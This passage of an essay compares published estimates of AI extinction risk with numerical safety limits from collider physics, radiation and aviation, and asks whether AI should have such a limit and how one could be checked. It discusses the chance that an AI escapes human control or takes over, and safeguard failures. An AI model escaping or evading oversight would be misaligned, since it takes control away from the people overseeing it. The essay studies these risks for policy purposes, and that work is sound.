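It exceeds Kent's limit for present lives by 13 orders of magnitude and the individual radiation standard by four. It is 100 times the UK's upper limit for a member of the public, which is the most lenient standard in the table.

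For comparison, US aviation guidance requires any failure that would be catastrophic for an airliner to be less likely than one in a billion per flight hour. A 1% annual risk of extinction from AI is about one in a million per hour, which is 1,000 times the limit for a failure that could kill a few hundred people.

Lower estimates of AI risk still exceed the limits. The next table shows how many times smaller each would have to be to meet them.

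| Limit | Hubinger (10% in ten years) | 2023 survey (5% in 100 years) | Forecasters (2% by 2100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK upper limit for an individual | 100 | 5 | 3 |
| Individual radiation standard | 10,000 | 500 | 300 |
| Asteroid test | 10 million | 500,000 | 300,000 |
| One expected death in ten years | 800 million | 40 million | 20 million |
| Kent, present lives only | 10 trillion | 500 billion | 300 billion |

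These conversions spread the risk evenly over time, which is probably wrong. Hubinger thinks today's models pose little risk, so most of his 10% must fall in later years. If the first five years carried no risk, the rate in the next five would be about 2% a year. A yearly limit therefore has to hold in the worst year, because a company could be right that its current models meet the limit even though the risk over the whole decade would far exceed what it allows.

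Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics, put the risk below 0.01%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*. If that covers a century, it allows a risk of up to one in a million a year, which just meets the individual radiation standard but could be up to a billion times Kent's limit. So even a low estimate of AI extinction risk can be higher than Kent would have accepted for a collider.

### If the estimates are poor

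Axios notes that there is no scientific way to determine these odds. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

People's guesses about the probability of extinction from AI can easily change even when the evidence about AI has not. In March 2026, about 180 people went to a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed by a discussion in which the host raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers that 89 of them gave before and after. The median estimate of the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range in about an hour. Among 15 people who had heard little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. The audience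 had chosen to attend, so these are not typical views.

Agreement between estimates is not necessarily reassuring either. Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 question and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among researchers. But 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the models are probably repeating what people have written. If so, many such answers provide little more evidence than one.

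If Hubinger's estimate is 100 times too high, the risk is about one in 10,000 a year, which only just meets the most lenient limit. The estimate would have to be 10,000 times too high for the risk to meet the individual radiation standard, and an error that large is possible.

An error of ten trillion, which Kent's limit would require, is difficult to imagine as a slip of judgement. But it could come about in another way. If some unknown fact makes an AI takeover impossible, as the laws of physics may make dangerous strangelets impossible, the true risk is zero and every limit is met at once. To rely on this, a person has to be extremely confident that such a fact exists. Suppose the risk is 1% a year if Hubinger's reasoning is right and zero if it is wrong. The largest chance that a person could give to his being right is then:

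- one in 100 to meet the UK's upper individual limit
- one in 10,000 to meet the individual radiation standard
- one in ten million to meet the asteroid test
- one in ten trillion to meet Kent's limit for present lives.

Many thoughtful people would give him less than one chance in 100, but hardly anyone could justify one in ten million on a question about which specialists disagree. Poor estimates are therefore a reason to doubt that the risk is 10%, but they cannot establish that it is below the stricter limits.

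### Why an estimate is not a bound

Comparing Hubinger's 10% with RHIC's 2 × 10⁻⁸ means comparing a belief with an upper bound. Anyone could inspect the argument behind the RHIC figure, change an assumption and recalculate the bound, as Kent did. Hubinger's estimate can't be reworked this way because it has no published calculation behind it.

If a sound upper bound on an activity's extinction probability is below a limit, the activity meets that limit. An estimate below the limit shows only that the person who made it believes the activity meets it. LeCun's "below 0.01%" is an estimate, although it is worded as a bound, because no evidence excludes a higher value.

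It is fairer to compare estimates with estimates and bounds with bounds. The RHIC reviewers' rough estimate for one kind of strangelet was 2 × 10⁻³⁵ over ten years, and Hubinger's figure for AI is more than 33 orders of magnitude higher. Only the enormous size of that gap is meaningful, not the exact number. RHIC had several upper bounds, while the only one available for AI is 100%, and nobody would go ahead at that risk.

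### Tegmark's Compton constant

Max Tegmark, who had worked with Bostrom on the selection effect in collider safety, wanted AI companies to calculate the risk from AI. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that Tegmark and three of his MIT students proposed a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said. He hoped that if several companies calculated it and agreed, governments would find the political will for global safety rules.

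Tegmark's own figure was 90%. It is conditional on someone building a highly advanced AI, and it has no date attached. It also concerns an existential threat from losing control, which need not end in extinction. To compare it with a yearly limit, we would have to multiply it by the chance that someone builds such a system in a given period and by the chance that everyone dies if people lose control of it. If each of those were 50% over the next decade, for example, the extinction risk would be

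0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 22%

If the chance of building the system were only 2%, the result would be 0.9%. So Tegmark's 90% and Hubinger's 10% are compatible, and a headline that puts them side by side exaggerates the disagreement.

The Guardian wrote that Compton approved the bomb test after calculating odds slightly below "one in three million". Pearl Buck had reported three in a million. The slip makes Compton look nine times as cautious as he reportedly was. With today's population, three in a million means 24,000 expected deaths, while one in three million means about 2,700. (Kent notes that the original figure caused no controversy among American Weekly's readers in 1959.)

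A more serious problem with the name is that it is doubtful anyone ever calculated such a probability. The real precedent is the argument by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller that a fire in the atmosphere could not sustain itself, which included a margin for error that other physicists could check. An equivalent for AI would be to show that a given system lacks some ability it would need to escape control. That is possible for weak systems and gets harder as they improve.

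Still, Tegmark's proposal would force a company to write down its assumptions. If one developer arrived at 5% and another at 90%, outsiders could see where their calculations differed, which they couldn't do if each gave only its estimate. The danger is that companies might agree because they share blind spots or an interest in a low answer.

### Should AI have a numerical limit?

Few people have named a tolerable extinction risk for AI. Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter" of 2% is the total risk he would personally accept from advanced AI. Spread over ten years, it would allow a risk of 0.2% a year, or 16 million expected deaths annually. That annual risk is 2,000 times the individual radiation standard. Hubinger's estimate is at least five times higher than Aaronson's limit, while Kent's figure of 10⁻¹⁵ is far lower.

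It matters when people choose the limit, whatever its value, because a developer who estimates the risk first can always pick a limit above the estimate. In the risk-management standards that Ziosi and colleagues review, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyses any risks. Kent asked for the same order in assessments of collider risk.

The usual objection is that nobody could verify that a developer had met the limit. AI has one advantage here, since a company can run a million copies of a model at once. Three years without a serious escape would give three million copy-years of evidence, enough to show with 95% confidence that such escapes happen less than once per million copy-years. But a million copies could still average nearly one escape a year within that bound. The calculation also assumes that the copies fail independently, whereas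 identical systems may all fail in the same unfamiliar situation. The result would not apply to the next model, which will have different abilities.

No existing test can show that AI meets a limit of 10⁻¹⁵, or even 10⁻⁶. A developer under pressure to meet such a limit might simply write a safety case that arrives at the required number. This is a strong reason not to treat a small calculated probability as proof of safety, but a much weaker reason to reject limits altogether, because a crude measurement can detect a large violation. If the estimates were accurate only to within a factor of 1,000, an estimate of 1% a year would still be clearly above one in a million.

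A limit on risk can also be a rule that is easier to check than a probability. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. For AI, a developer might have to show that no single failed safeguard could lead to a catastrophe. Inspectors could test this by switching off one safeguard at a time. After a failure like the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters, the important question would be which other safeguards could have prevented a catastrophe. The rule would not produce an extinction probability, and it would miss failures that defeat several safeguards together.

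Developers often look at marginal risk instead, which is the danger a model adds to what would exist without it. If a chatbot gives no more help with a biological weapon than a library does, its marginal risk is close to zero, however dangerous the information is. This is a sensible way to judge a particular release, and it avoids blaming a company for risks it cannot affect.

However, other AI companies create much of the danger that serves as the baseline. According to Maxwell, Coxon said Anthropic keeps racing towards superintelligence because it fears that others would build it less responsibly. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Suppose 20 successive releases each add half a percentage point to the risk of extinction. Together they add 10 percentage points, even though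 each developer can say that its own release changed little.

Kent described a similar argument, a looser version of the asteroid test in which the existing risks can be man-made, such as nuclear war. Under that version, each danger that people create raises the limit on acceptable risk for the next. If an AI race had a 10% chance of killing everyone, a new technology with a 9% chance of doing so would look acceptable.

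Assessing marginal risk still requires a limit, because someone must decide how much added risk is tolerable. Gowers points out that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. Raising it by the same amount would cause as many deaths on average. To keep expected deaths below one, a single release could add no more than about a one in eight billion chance of extinction.
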